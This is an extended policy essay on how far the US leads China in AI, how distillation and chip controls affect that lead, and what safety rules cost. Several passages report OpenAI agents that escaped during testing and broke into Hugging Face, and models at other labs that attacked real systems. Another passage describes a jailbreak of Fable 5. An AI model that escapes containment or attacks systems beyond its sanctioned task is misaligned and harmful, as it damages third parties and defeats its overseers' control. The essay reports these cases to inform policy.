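Motives matter most when a claim depends on the speaker's word. When Amodei estimates what AI agents might do within a year, listeners have to rely partly on his judgment, so it is fair to ask what he gains. But engineers can examine the code when Anthropic reports a flaw in an operating system, and the break-in at Hugging Face happened regardless of who benefits from talking about it. Disclosure and outside testing help by letting people check claims they would otherwise have to take on trust.

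Hardly anyone in this argument is disinterested, and the same test applies to people who profit when there are no rules. Andreessen's story has no name for them, although venture capitalists such as Sacks and Andreessen himself are obvious examples. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Hoffman, another investor, disclosed his firm's investment in Anthropic when he defended the company as "one of the good guys".

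Rivalry with China is profitable as well. Defense Daily's *AI-Focused Defense Firms Increase Lobbying Expenditures by More Than 60 Percent* reports that dozens of AI defense startups spent over $10 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, while spending by traditional weapons makers stayed flat. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argues that the industry uses the idea of an arms race to win government favors and avoid scrutiny of military AI's safety.

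Anthropic has a stake in this argument too. In December 2025 its head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, testified to a Senate subcommittee about competition with China. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, describes Anthropic as the fourth most valuable private company in the world. Anthropic would gain from measures that hold back Chinese developers, although it has also given up revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control. This stake doesn't make the warnings about China false. But a defense startup would probably say that China was catching up whether or not it was, so testing the claim requires comparing the two countries' models.

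## How far ahead is the United States, and how much of the lead would a slowdown cost?

Most careful estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese AI models four to nine months behind the best American ones. The range is wide partly because people measure different things.

The most common way to measure the lead is to compare when American and Chinese models reached similar test scores. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score per model. For each day, it takes the best Chinese score so far and counts how long ago an American model first beat it. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had yet beaten o3, which OpenAI had released in April, so China was about eight months behind. Between 2023 and 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

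A gap measured this way grows by one day every day until a Chinese lab releases a better model, and then it suddenly shrinks. People can therefore get a frightening or a comforting figure by choosing which week to measure.

Estimates of the lead also depend on the choice of tests. In April 2026 the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. By DeepSeek's own results, the model was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI put it about eight months behind, using tests it had chosen in advance, some of them not public. In its technical report, quoted by Lawfare, DeepSeek acknowledged a lag of three to six months.

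In July Moonshot, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Those two models were then 37 and seven days old, respectively, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* But a joint assessment by the American and British governments found Kimi K3 closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities, Chris McGuire wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations. Both findings can be right because they measure different skills. The cyber result is more relevant to the national security argument.

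Two other estimates suggest that the lead narrowed in 2026. NDTV reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

One can also compare computing power, which largely determines how good a lab's models can be. The ratio of American to Chinese computing power depends on what one counts. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, or roughly seven to one. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, compares the computing power available to each country's top labs, including what Chinese labs rent abroad, and gets 16 to one. 80,000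 Hours gives a ratio of about 50 to one for the production of computing power.

Expert judgment is the least reliable guide, because the experts often have a commercial interest in the answer. Tang Jie, who heads the Chinese developer Zhipu (also called Z.ai), suggested in early 2026 that the gap might be widening. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that in June, when Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Fable by early 2027, Tang replied that it "won't take that long".

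| Estimate | Lag in months | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average | All leading Chinese models, many benchmarks |
| CAISI, April 2026 | About 8 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects |
| DeepSeek, April 2026 | 3 to 6 | Its own model |
| David Sacks, June 2026 | 6 to 9 | His judgment |
| US and UK governments, 2026 | About 6 | Kimi K3, cyber capabilities only |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | 4 to 7 | Leading Chinese open-weight models |
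| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | 4 on average | Best open-weight models against best closed ones |

All the figures except Sacks's are based on models that outsiders can test, so they miss part of the lead. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models to themselves for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds two months to account for this, which would bring Epoch's average to nine months, but the adjustment is one author's guess.

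### How a gap of 3% can be a gap of months

The Next Web (2026) reported in April that the American lead had "collapsed to 2.7%", citing Stanford University's AI Index. The number comes from Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 and ByteDance's best model scored 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7% of ByteDance's score.

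This percentage means very little, because the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, the gap would fall to 1.6% without any change in how users vote. A 39-point gap means that users prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) mentions that voters preferred GPT-5 to its cheaper version, GPT-5 mini, by the same margin. Many everyday questions are too easy to show which of two good models is better.

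Ordinary exam scores have a related problem. They can't go above 100%, so the gap between two models shrinks as both approach that limit. In the CAISI tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 100% on a mathematics competition and DeepSeek V4 got 97%. On PortBench, a non-public test of rewriting software in another programming language, GPT-5.5 got 78% and DeepSeek got 44%. In CAISI's statistical model, the same gap in ability can produce both results. The model implies that GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 12 times as good as DeepSeek's. If DeepSeek solves a type of task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time, a difference of 43 points. If DeepSeek already solves it 97% of the time, the difference is less than three points.

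In October Bloomberg Intelligence reported a gap of 3% on another benchmark, LiveBench, where DeepSeek's newest model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's scored 83.4. The gap had been 15% earlier in the year and 9% in May, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, so Chinese models were catching up on that test. Converting the remaining 2.3 points into months would require knowing how long American models took to gain their last 2.3 points.

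By late November, other rankings showed the opposite. On an index from Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* attributes the gap partly to a jump in American capabilities and partly to a recent change in how the index works.

### Where the lead comes from, and how China follows

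America's lead in computing power owes a lot to export controls. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. China also can't make enough of the special memory that AI chips need. 80,000 Hours expects that by the end of 2027 about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power will come from American chips, which Chinese companies buy legally, smuggle or rent in other countries. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because they had rented servers there and sending the training data over the internet could have taken months.

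China has plenty of electricity, but that doesn't make up for its shortage of chips. Epoch AI adds that the software for Chinese chips is buggy and poorly documented, so Chinese developers will probably prefer to train on Western chips for at least the next few years.

ChinaTalk's December 2026 analysis starts from America's 16-to-one advantage in computing power. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, the Institute for Progress calculates that this advantage should put America about 13 months ahead of China. The observed lead is only about half that. The institute attributes the difference to distillation, which it thinks lets Chinese companies recover about 6.5 months. 80,000 Hours likens this to giving them four times as many chips.

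Distillation works well because it lets a lab skip the most expensive part of training. American companies now use more than half of their computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and learns from its successes and failures. A Chinese lab can train its model on the solutions that an American model found this way. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that when DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

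Chinese labs have other ways to follow, which ChinaTalk calls "drafting", after cyclists who ride behind a leader to save energy. They can read about a technique an American lab has already shown to work, hire people who know it, or steal it. They can also wait a few months and buy the same training data far more cheaply. For these reasons, ChinaTalk suspects following is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months.

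Anson Ho of Epoch is more skeptical about the other channels. Ideas flow in both directions, since American labs can read Chinese papers too. A lab that learned a rival's secret on the day of a release would still need perhaps three months to train a new model with it, and the rival would keep making progress in the meantime. He does agree that distillation can make up for a several-fold difference in computing power, but probably not a tenfold one.

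American companies have recently made distillation harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic reports early evidence that distillers are collecting 90% to 99% less data, though it expects attackers to find ways around this. Programming is especially hard to protect, because a model that edits files and runs tests on a customer's computer has to show what it is doing. Chinese labs can record those actions and run the code to check whether they worked. Coding may also be one of the most important capabilities to protect, because AI needs it to help build better AI.

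### Limiting inputs and delaying releases

ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power to take away a chunk of America's lead, but probably not all of it. Each further step in capability takes a multiple of the computing power of the last, so a company that gives up half its chips loses much less than half its progress.

The Institute for Progress figures allow a rough estimate. If a 16-to-one advantage in computing power is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth 3.25 months. If American labs gave up half of their computing power, their advantage would fall to eight to one and their lead would shrink by 3.25 months, or about half of what remains after distillation. If they gave up three-quarters, they would lose 6.5 months, which is all of the remaining lead. ChinaTalk's conclusion therefore looks right for a moderate cut but too optimistic for a very deep one, unless Chinese labs also slow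 down for lack of new American models to copy.

Longer testing before release should reduce the lead less than slowing development would. Suppose American companies keep building but hold each model back for an extra six months. If Chinese labs depended entirely on copying released models, they would get everything six months later, and the gap in what the two countries' labs could build would grow. If they didn't copy at all, that gap would stay the same, but a seven-month lead in released models would shrink to one month, and American customers would be using models barely better than Chinese ones.

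Because development continues during a delay, the delay protects the lead but does nothing about dangers that arise inside a company. For example, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped during testing. Advocates who fear that kind of accident need pacing, which uses up the lead.

### A simple formula

Suppose America is *L* months ahead and both countries are moving at the same speed, which we call 1. America then slows to speed *r*, and China's speed becomes *q*. Every month, China closes the gap by *q* − *r* months of progress, so the lead lasts *L*/(*q* − *r*) months.

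If America has a seven-month lead and slows to half speed (*r* = 0.5), the lead lasts 14 months if China carries on as before (*q* = 1). But if half of China's progress depends on America's, having fewer new American models to copy cuts China's speed by half as much as America's, to 0.75, and the lead lasts 28 months. The table applies the same assumption to other slowdowns.

| America's speed | Lead lasts, if China doesn't slow | Lead lasts, if half of China's progress depends on America's |
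|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 28 months | 56 months |
| 0.5 | 14 months | 28 months |
| 0 (a pause) | 7 months | 14 months |

Safety researchers care more about how much extra time they get. A country that spends 14 months at half speed makes seven months' worth of progress, so it gains seven months, the same as from a seven-month pause. Every slowdown in the middle column gains exactly seven months, as in Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down by as much as they are ahead. Every slowdown in the last column gains 14 months.

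A short slowdown uses up only part of the lead. Six months at half speed would shrink the lead by three months if China didn't slow down, and by a month and a half if it did.

The half is the weakest number here. The Institute for Progress estimated how far behind Chinese labs would be without distillation, not how fast they would move. If America slowed down, Chinese labs would still have several months' worth of American models to learn from, so they might not slow at all at first. They would slow later, as they ran out of things to copy, and a lab that could only copy would never get ahead.

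The formula also uses a single number for the lead, which differs between coding and hacking, and it assumes steady speeds even though progress comes in jumps. It leaves out possible Chinese responses, such as spending much more on AI if the government saw a chance to overtake the United States, which would raise *q*. It also treats the lead as safe until it reaches zero, although American military leaders might worry well before then.

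Stopping distillation might not give America any more time for a slowdown, though it would leave America further ahead if it never slowed down. With distillation, the American lead is 6.5 months. If half of China's progress depends on America's, China would slow down too, which would leave 13 months for a slowdown. If America could stop distillation altogether, its lead would grow to about 13 months, but China would no longer depend on American models, so the time for a slowdown would still be about 13 months. A different estimate of China's dependence would change the comparison.

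Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington who wanted America to get further ahead before slowing down how large a lead would be enough. None of them had a clear answer. By the formula, to gain an extra year, America needs to be 12 months ahead if China won't slow, or six months ahead if half of China's progress depends on America's. But Qian doubts that any number would satisfy them, because people also worry about China's engineers, power plants and data, most of which make little difference to who has the best models in the next year or two. For example, of 100 leading Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

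### The November chip rule

A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to close the biggest gap in the export controls. It requires licenses for certain overseas data centers that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China. Guidance from December 1 gives some operators already renting to these companies until February 17, 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

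Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents its training compute and prefers foreign providers. Anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* said the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all foreign computing power, and that Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. Z.ai's next flagship model is also late. The new rule can't explain most of that delay, since the model was due the month the rule took effect. One source blamed better safeguards against distillation, and thought the rule could push the release into 2027.

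If Moonshot released models half as often and each improved on the last by as much as before, its speed would fall to 0.5, and America could move at half speed without losing any ground to it. But the lead depends on whichever Chinese developer is best, and some of the others are better protected. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, and DeepSeek and Z.ai have been working with Huawei on systems that use its chips. Middlemen may also find computing power to rent in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan.

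For the industry as a whole, the effect may be modest. The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another fifth. If China lost all of its remote access, America's advantage in computing power would rise from 16 to one to about 21 to one. That adds a little over a month to the lead, if each doubling of the advantage adds 3.25 months. The lead would reach about 16 months if America also stopped smuggling and distillation completely, though no government enforces its rules perfectly. Anthropic thinks America could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing these loopholes.

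Chip controls can extend the lead without weakening any safety rule, so people on both sides of the regulation debate can support them. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend extending the lead, partly to allow more time to manage risks. Sacks said that "every month counts", but as AI czar he pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales.

### How much could these estimates be wrong?

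Estimates of how much copying helps Chinese labs are shaky. In the experiments that Ho reviews, distillation reduced the computing power needed by a factor of several on one science test and by a factor of hundreds or more on a mathematics test, so the average depends heavily on which skills are counted. Nathan Lambert similarly calls the benefits "very jagged" in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. Saif Khan also estimates that China's lag could almost double without distillation, but he has written for the Institute for Progress, so his estimate may not be independent of the institute's. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3 and credits changes to the model's architecture. If copying matters less than ChinaTalk thinks, Chinese labs would slow down less when American ones did, and the left-hand figures in the table would be more accurate.

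A shortage of chips might also make Chinese labs more inventive. They have good reason to try risky ideas that could save computing power, and DeepSeek has found some important ones. Ho still doubts that labs with less computing power innovate faster overall. Testing an idea takes a lot of computing power, and labs with more of it developed modern language models and the first reasoning models. Most of China's inventions also reach American labs quickly because Chinese companies publish them.

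ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, seems to think that copying holds China back. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models, reportedly to avoid angering the White House, but also because copying Claude would make Claude hard to surpass. If other Chinese labs follow him, they may fall further behind at first but later depend much less on what America does.

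The most serious objection is that a lead of the same number of months may soon mean a much larger gap in capability. According to scaling01, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete doubles about every four months, so a country seven months ahead has AI that can complete tasks about 3.4 times as long as its rival's AI can. If AI sped up research enough to cut the doubling time to two months, the same lead would mean tasks 11 times as long. Even a short lead might then decide the outcome, despite Abiri's doubts that leads last, and a country that slowed down just before research sped up would lose ground when it mattered most.

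But automated research also needs chips. A Chinese lab with a model as good as the best American one could run far fewer copies of it, so its research would still be slower. Ho expects this to widen the gap between rich and poor labs even if the gap in computing power stays the same. America's advantage in chips would therefore give it some protection after a slowdown, if the country kept those chips and companies could resume using them at full speed.

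## What do safety rules cost AI companies, and what security do they buy?

A frontier developer probably needs a few thousand hours of work to comply with a disclosure law in its first year. Waiting for permission to release a model could cost the same company billions of dollars. Most published estimates cover only the paperwork, but the argument about competition with China is about delay.

### Paperwork

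Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed that companies with very large models or computing clusters report on them every quarter. It estimated that this would take 5,000 hours a year across up to 15 companies, or 333 hours each. Will Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, reports in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025) that three industry groups called this estimate far too low. Rinehart also asked three chatbots how many hours one company would need in the first year, and they estimated about 280, 380 and 1,140.

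He used the same method on a June 2025 draft of New York's RAISE Act, which was stricter than the final law. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025) estimates that compliance would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year. Chatbots' guesses are weak evidence, but even the highest one implies a small cost. At $395 an hour, the highest rate in Rinehart's earlier article, 2,810 hours would cost $1.1 million. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold where the heavier duties begin. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*, so it took in $1.1 million about every 18 minutes.

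The true cost could be several times higher. Rinehart cites a 2018 government review of 200 official paperwork estimates. It found that one was too low by as much as $270 million and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Even if compliance with the New York draft cost ten times the highest guess, it would take only about 2% of that smaller company's revenue.

The figures in the billions in this debate mostly come from laws that cover far more businesses than frontier safety laws do. California's new privacy rules on risk assessments and automated decisions could apply to as many as 52,326 businesses. AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions, was so broad that a state agency warned it might cover Excel workbooks. Rinehart (2025), in *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, estimates that the bill would cost each company $2 million to $6 million over ten years.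 Frontier laws apply to only a handful of developers. New York's law, for example, excludes companies that only use or build on other firms' models (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

California's frontier law overlaps with others besides New York's. *SB 53 FAQs*, which a supporter of the California bill wrote while it was under debate, notes that a Michigan bill also required a published safety policy. The European Union's code of practice for its AI Act, which applies to American companies that offer their models in Europe, requires one too. A company that has written one policy can adapt it for the next law, but it still needs lawyers to track the differences in definitions and deadlines. That work grows with every state that passes a similar law.

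Estimates of the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act differ widely as percentages because some AI systems are far more expensive to develop than others. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites studies that put the cost as high as €400,000 for some systems, or 17% of development costs. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) puts it at between 0.07% and 1.34% of the investment in a large general-purpose model. The Future Society supports strict rules, but its estimates are the higher ones in euros, at about €820,000 for a model trained with 10²⁴ operations and €1.4 million for one trained with 10²⁶. A bill of €400,000 is 17% of a €2.4 million project but 0.02% of a €2 billion one.

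The Future Society makes compliance look relatively less expensive by counting the full price of the chips, which a company can reuse for other models. *SB 53 FAQs* cites an estimate that a training run at California's threshold cost $70 million in mid-2024, and €1.4 million is about 2% of that. The Future Society also had to base its estimate on a draft of the Act, before the EU had written detailed standards. An industry group complained that the final code was still too prescriptive, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* estimates that the code's safety chapter applies to only five to 15 companies worldwide.

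### The price of a month

In the same analysis, The Future Society assumes that five people need three months to evaluate a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, and that the work takes a third longer for each tenfold increase in computing power. Evaluating a model at 10²⁶ would therefore take more than five months. The salaries are trivial, but the time is more worrying for anyone who cares about the race, because five months is most of the six-to-nine-month lead that David Sacks claimed for the United States.

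Companies can avoid most of that delay by testing a model during training or by using more testers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company, the American and British governments and several outside groups spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards in the weeks before release. However, experienced testers are harder to find than money, and a rule that makes them fill in forms leaves them less time to look for dangers.

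Requiring approval before release delays a model by the time the regulator takes to decide. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that the burden would be light, since compliance would cost a small fraction of what development does and only a few companies can do frontier training runs, each once or twice a year. Companies now release models more often than that, and a regulator might have to review each new version. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi mentions three recent versions of Claude Opus alone.

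Anthropic's revenue gives a rough estimate of what waiting for approval would cost. It was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the previous quarter, or about 13% growth a month. If every product improvement had reached customers a month later, Anthropic would have earned about $2 billion less that quarter. This is close to an upper limit, because some growth comes from customers finding new uses for old models, and because customers have less reason to leave if the rule delays every company equally. But even a tenth of that loss would be far more than the cost of the paperwork, so the cost of an approval regime depends mainly on how long approval takes.

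### Nineteen days without Fable

The US government unintentionally tested such a delay in June 2026. On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of its strongest model: Mythos 5, and Fable 5, which had extra safeguards for general use. At 1 p.m. Washington time on June 12, officials gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw them, according to Demir (2026), in *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models*. Later that afternoon, the Commerce Department sent a letter barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's employees, from the models under export controls, so the company switched both off for everyone.

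The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique mostly consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws. *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government* (Kahn, 2026) reports that more than 100 cybersecurity experts supported the company in an open letter. Sacks, however, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Ban Sparks Global Concern*, said that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak and that Dario Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

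The Commerce Department relaxed the controls on Mythos on June 26 and lifted those on Fable on June 30. Fable returned the next day with a new filter that blocked the reported jailbreak more than 99% of the time.

The order seems to have cost Anthropic little revenue. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compares forecasts from before and after it. The forecast for annualized revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion, partly because Anthropic's coding product ran on older models that the order did not cover. But the risk of a bad outcome grew. The chance that Anthropic would go public by late May 2027 fell from 88% to 78%, and the low end of the forecast for its market value fell from $750 billion to $627 billion. The forecasts mostly recovered when the order ended, and Anthropic priced its shares on November 18, about four weeks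 earlier than FutureSearch had expected. These forecasts are one forecaster's judgments, and other news also affected them.

Anthropic did grow more slowly in the third quarter, but thezvi blames unpopular models, stronger competition and Fable's data rules. Anthropic had decided before the order to keep Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and it admitted that this carried "real costs". This voluntary precaution may therefore have cost the company more than the government's ban.

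The order's effect on trust is harder to measure. Anthropic warned investors that the government could issue a similar order again, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that the order could have a "chilling effect" on research and push foreign customers toward products made in their own countries. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, responded by warning against dependence on a few powerful AI tools. If foreign governments and companies stop relying on American AI because Washington can switch it off overnight, the United States loses some of the influence that opponents of regulation want to protect.

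There is no sign that the order reduced the country's technical lead. It stopped sales for nineteen days, which is 7% to 10% of a lead of six to nine months, but it did not stop development. It could have slowed research by locking foreign employees out of the models, although nobody has published evidence that it did.

Opponents of an approval regime can fairly point out that an official review did not protect Anthropic. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the government had finished testing Fable and approved its release before the order came. The government also had a political quarrel with the company, and any government that can block a model can use that power to punish its developer. Supporters can answer that the order shows what happens without a proper law. The Commerce Department gave no detailed reasons and did not have to meet a published standard or a deadline.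 Anthropic still wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A law could require such a process, but it would also make blocking models a routine power instead of an emergency one.

### Does regulation slow innovation?

Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), provides the best evidence that regulation can hold back technology companies. The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in Europe and the United States before and after the law took effect in May 2018. In an early version of their study, the number of European deals fell by 17.6% relative to American ones, and the average deal shrank by 39.6%. Rebecca Janssen and her colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019 and found that the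 law drove out about a third of them, and that the number of new apps fell by half.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford argues that people blame such laws too much for Europe's weakness in technology. In Abiri's summary of her work, Europe lags mainly because of its fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labor markets. Her argument is compatible with the two studies, since Europe had those problems before 2018. They can explain why it was behind without explaining why investment fell that year. Bradford also accepts that privacy rules impose real costs, especially on small firms.

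Little of this applies to a law like SB 53, which requires a few very large companies to publish documents. GDPR covers almost anyone who handles Europeans' personal data, including a student with one app, and it restricts the ways many of them make money. It is a better guide to what could happen if legislators lowered SB 53's thresholds until startups had to comply, or if a long approval process made investors doubt that a new developer could reach the market.

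Some people argue that regulation can speed up innovation. In 1995 Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde proposed the Porter hypothesis, that well-designed environmental rules can lead companies to innovations that repay part or all of the cost of complying. Abiri writes that a review of 58 studies confirms that such rules "consistently drive innovation". In a 2017 review that he also cites, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato concluded more cautiously that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage innovation in cleaner technologies.

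The second conclusion is more plausible for AI. Pollution rules produce better ways to cut pollution, so safety rules should produce better ways to test and monitor models, which is a benefit but does not make the models more capable. Sometimes rules that protect people also lead to more capable technology. *Regulate or Compete?*, a 2023 essay from Navigating AI Risks, gives an example. In 1974, Congress limited cardholders' liability for credit card fraud, which left payment networks to bear the losses. The networks responded by developing one of the first commercial uses of neural networks, the technology behind today's AI models, to detect suspicious purchases. The example is a good one, but people rarely hear about the inventions that regulation prevented.

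Abiri's evidence from AI itself is thin. He reports that IBM needed 58% less time to clear outside data for use after it adopted common standards for recording where data came from. But IBM was describing its own program, which no law required. He also cites a survey in which 57% of institutional investors called regulatory clarity the main driver of growth, but the survey was about digital assets such as cryptocurrency.

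Anthropic supports regulation, but its filing for investors gives some support to the argument against it. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), the filing warns that tighter Western rules could let competitors in less regulated regions innovate and grow faster. Such filings list nearly everything that could go wrong, so the warning shows that Anthropic considers the risk real enough to mention, but not how large the risk is.

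### What happened at Hugging Face

Whether a rule is worth its cost depends on what it protects. The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, is the clearest case of poorly supervised development harming an American business. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls* that Hugging Face found two OpenAI models had carried out 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13, or about one every 25 seconds. No human supervisor could review an attack at that speed as it happened, so a developer needs automatic monitoring and a test environment that keeps the models contained.

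Londoño (2026) draws a different lesson in *Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He blames human error for the incidents at Anthropic and Meta, where testers had mistakenly given models internet access and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. He accepts that OpenAI's models showed a more serious loss of control, but says the episode alerted both companies involved to weaknesses they had not known about. He wants developers to use it as a "blueprint" for better test environments.

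That is a good argument against a pause, but it also supports government standards for test environments. If human error can let a model break into other people's computers, the government has the same reason to regulate those environments as it has to regulate laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to prevent the break-in but did not.

Most of the rules now in force or under debate would not have helped much with the break-in at Hugging Face. A review before release comes too late to prevent an accident during testing. SB 53 requires a report of loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and there are no reports of either at Hugging Face. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, came closer because it would have required safety procedures before training began. ZwillGen lists this requirement among the provisions that SB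 53 left out. Those procedures might not have stopped the break-in, but they would have been in place before testing started.

### Defenders need the models too

Londoño's main argument against a pause is that defenders need the strongest models. Criminals and foreign hackers can make up for a weaker model by having more people use it. If American companies stopped improving their models, he argues, attackers would eventually catch up. The security experts who opposed the June order similarly argued that scanning code for flaws is vital to defense. The order took Fable away for 19 days from the people using it to protect their systems, while anyone with a slightly weaker model could still attack those systems.

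The argument is much weaker against rules that control who gets a model first. Defenders who receive a model 30 days before everyone else can use that time to find and fix flaws before attackers can use the model to look for the same ones. The delay slows sales, but it improves security only if defenders act quickly and the list of trusted partners is long enough. A small hospital or water company is unlikely to be on that list.

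### Theft and misuse

Rules on information security fit the China argument best, because a country can lose its lead if rivals steal its technology. In 2023, a hacker stole details of OpenAI's technology from its internal systems, and Meta's LLaMA model leaked onto the internet. According to ASIS International, the EU's code requires developers of the most powerful models to prevent unauthorized copying of the model's weights, restrict physical access to the machines that hold them and plan for disloyal employees.

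Suppose the United States is seven months ahead, and a security rule delays its developers by two weeks. A thief who copied the best American model would erase that lead, at least until the next model appeared. On average, the rule saves more of the lead than it gives up if it reduces the chance of such a theft by more than about seven percentage points. Without a rule, a company may spend too little on this security, because the country bears the strategic loss.

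Disclosure rules also carry a small security risk, since attackers could use a published safety policy to find weaknesses. SB 53 lets companies remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. This exemption limits the risk, but companies can also use it to hide embarrassing information.

None of these rules binds a foreign hacker. In *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), the law firm BurgherGray asks whether the original version of the law would burden American developers while leaving foreign rivals "effectively untouched". The amended law covers any developer that offers a large enough model in New York, wherever it is based, but the state would struggle to collect a fine from a company in Hangzhou. The law also exempts models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

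Safeguards on American models can still delay attackers by forcing them to use weaker models. Open-weight models are about four months behind, so a safeguard on a new American model gives defenders roughly that long before an unprotected model can do the same things. A larger lead would give them more time, which is a reason for people who want strong safeguards to support a lead. Anyone who wants a lead also has a reason to protect the models that provide it.

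Other rules work whichever model an attacker uses. Someone who designs a dangerous virus with a Chinese model still has to obtain the DNA. Abiri wants to keep the screening of DNA orders as a defense against AI-assisted bioweapons. Rinehart, who opposed New York's bill, argued that the real danger was access to dangerous materials, not the AI systems. He and Abiri disagree about almost everything else in AI regulation, but a law requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders would address both men's concern without slowing AI developers.

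## Does China regulate AI, and would it slow down too?

On July 29, 2026, soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a reporter asked President Trump about new controls on AI. According to Mitchell, Trump said he was considering some but didn't want to come second to China, which he said "has virtually no controls."

Trump had given a different account in December 2025, when he said that Chinese companies had one place to go for approval and that it could turn them down. That account was much closer to the truth. A company has to satisfy the government before it can offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, which no American law requires. But officials mostly check what the chatbot says, and they put few limits on how powerful a company's models can be.

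### What Chinese rules require

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, enforces most of the rules. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could sway public opinion have had to file details of them with the regulator. Users can turn off personalized recommendations, and delivery apps must protect their drivers' pay and rest. Rules on deepfakes followed in January 2023.

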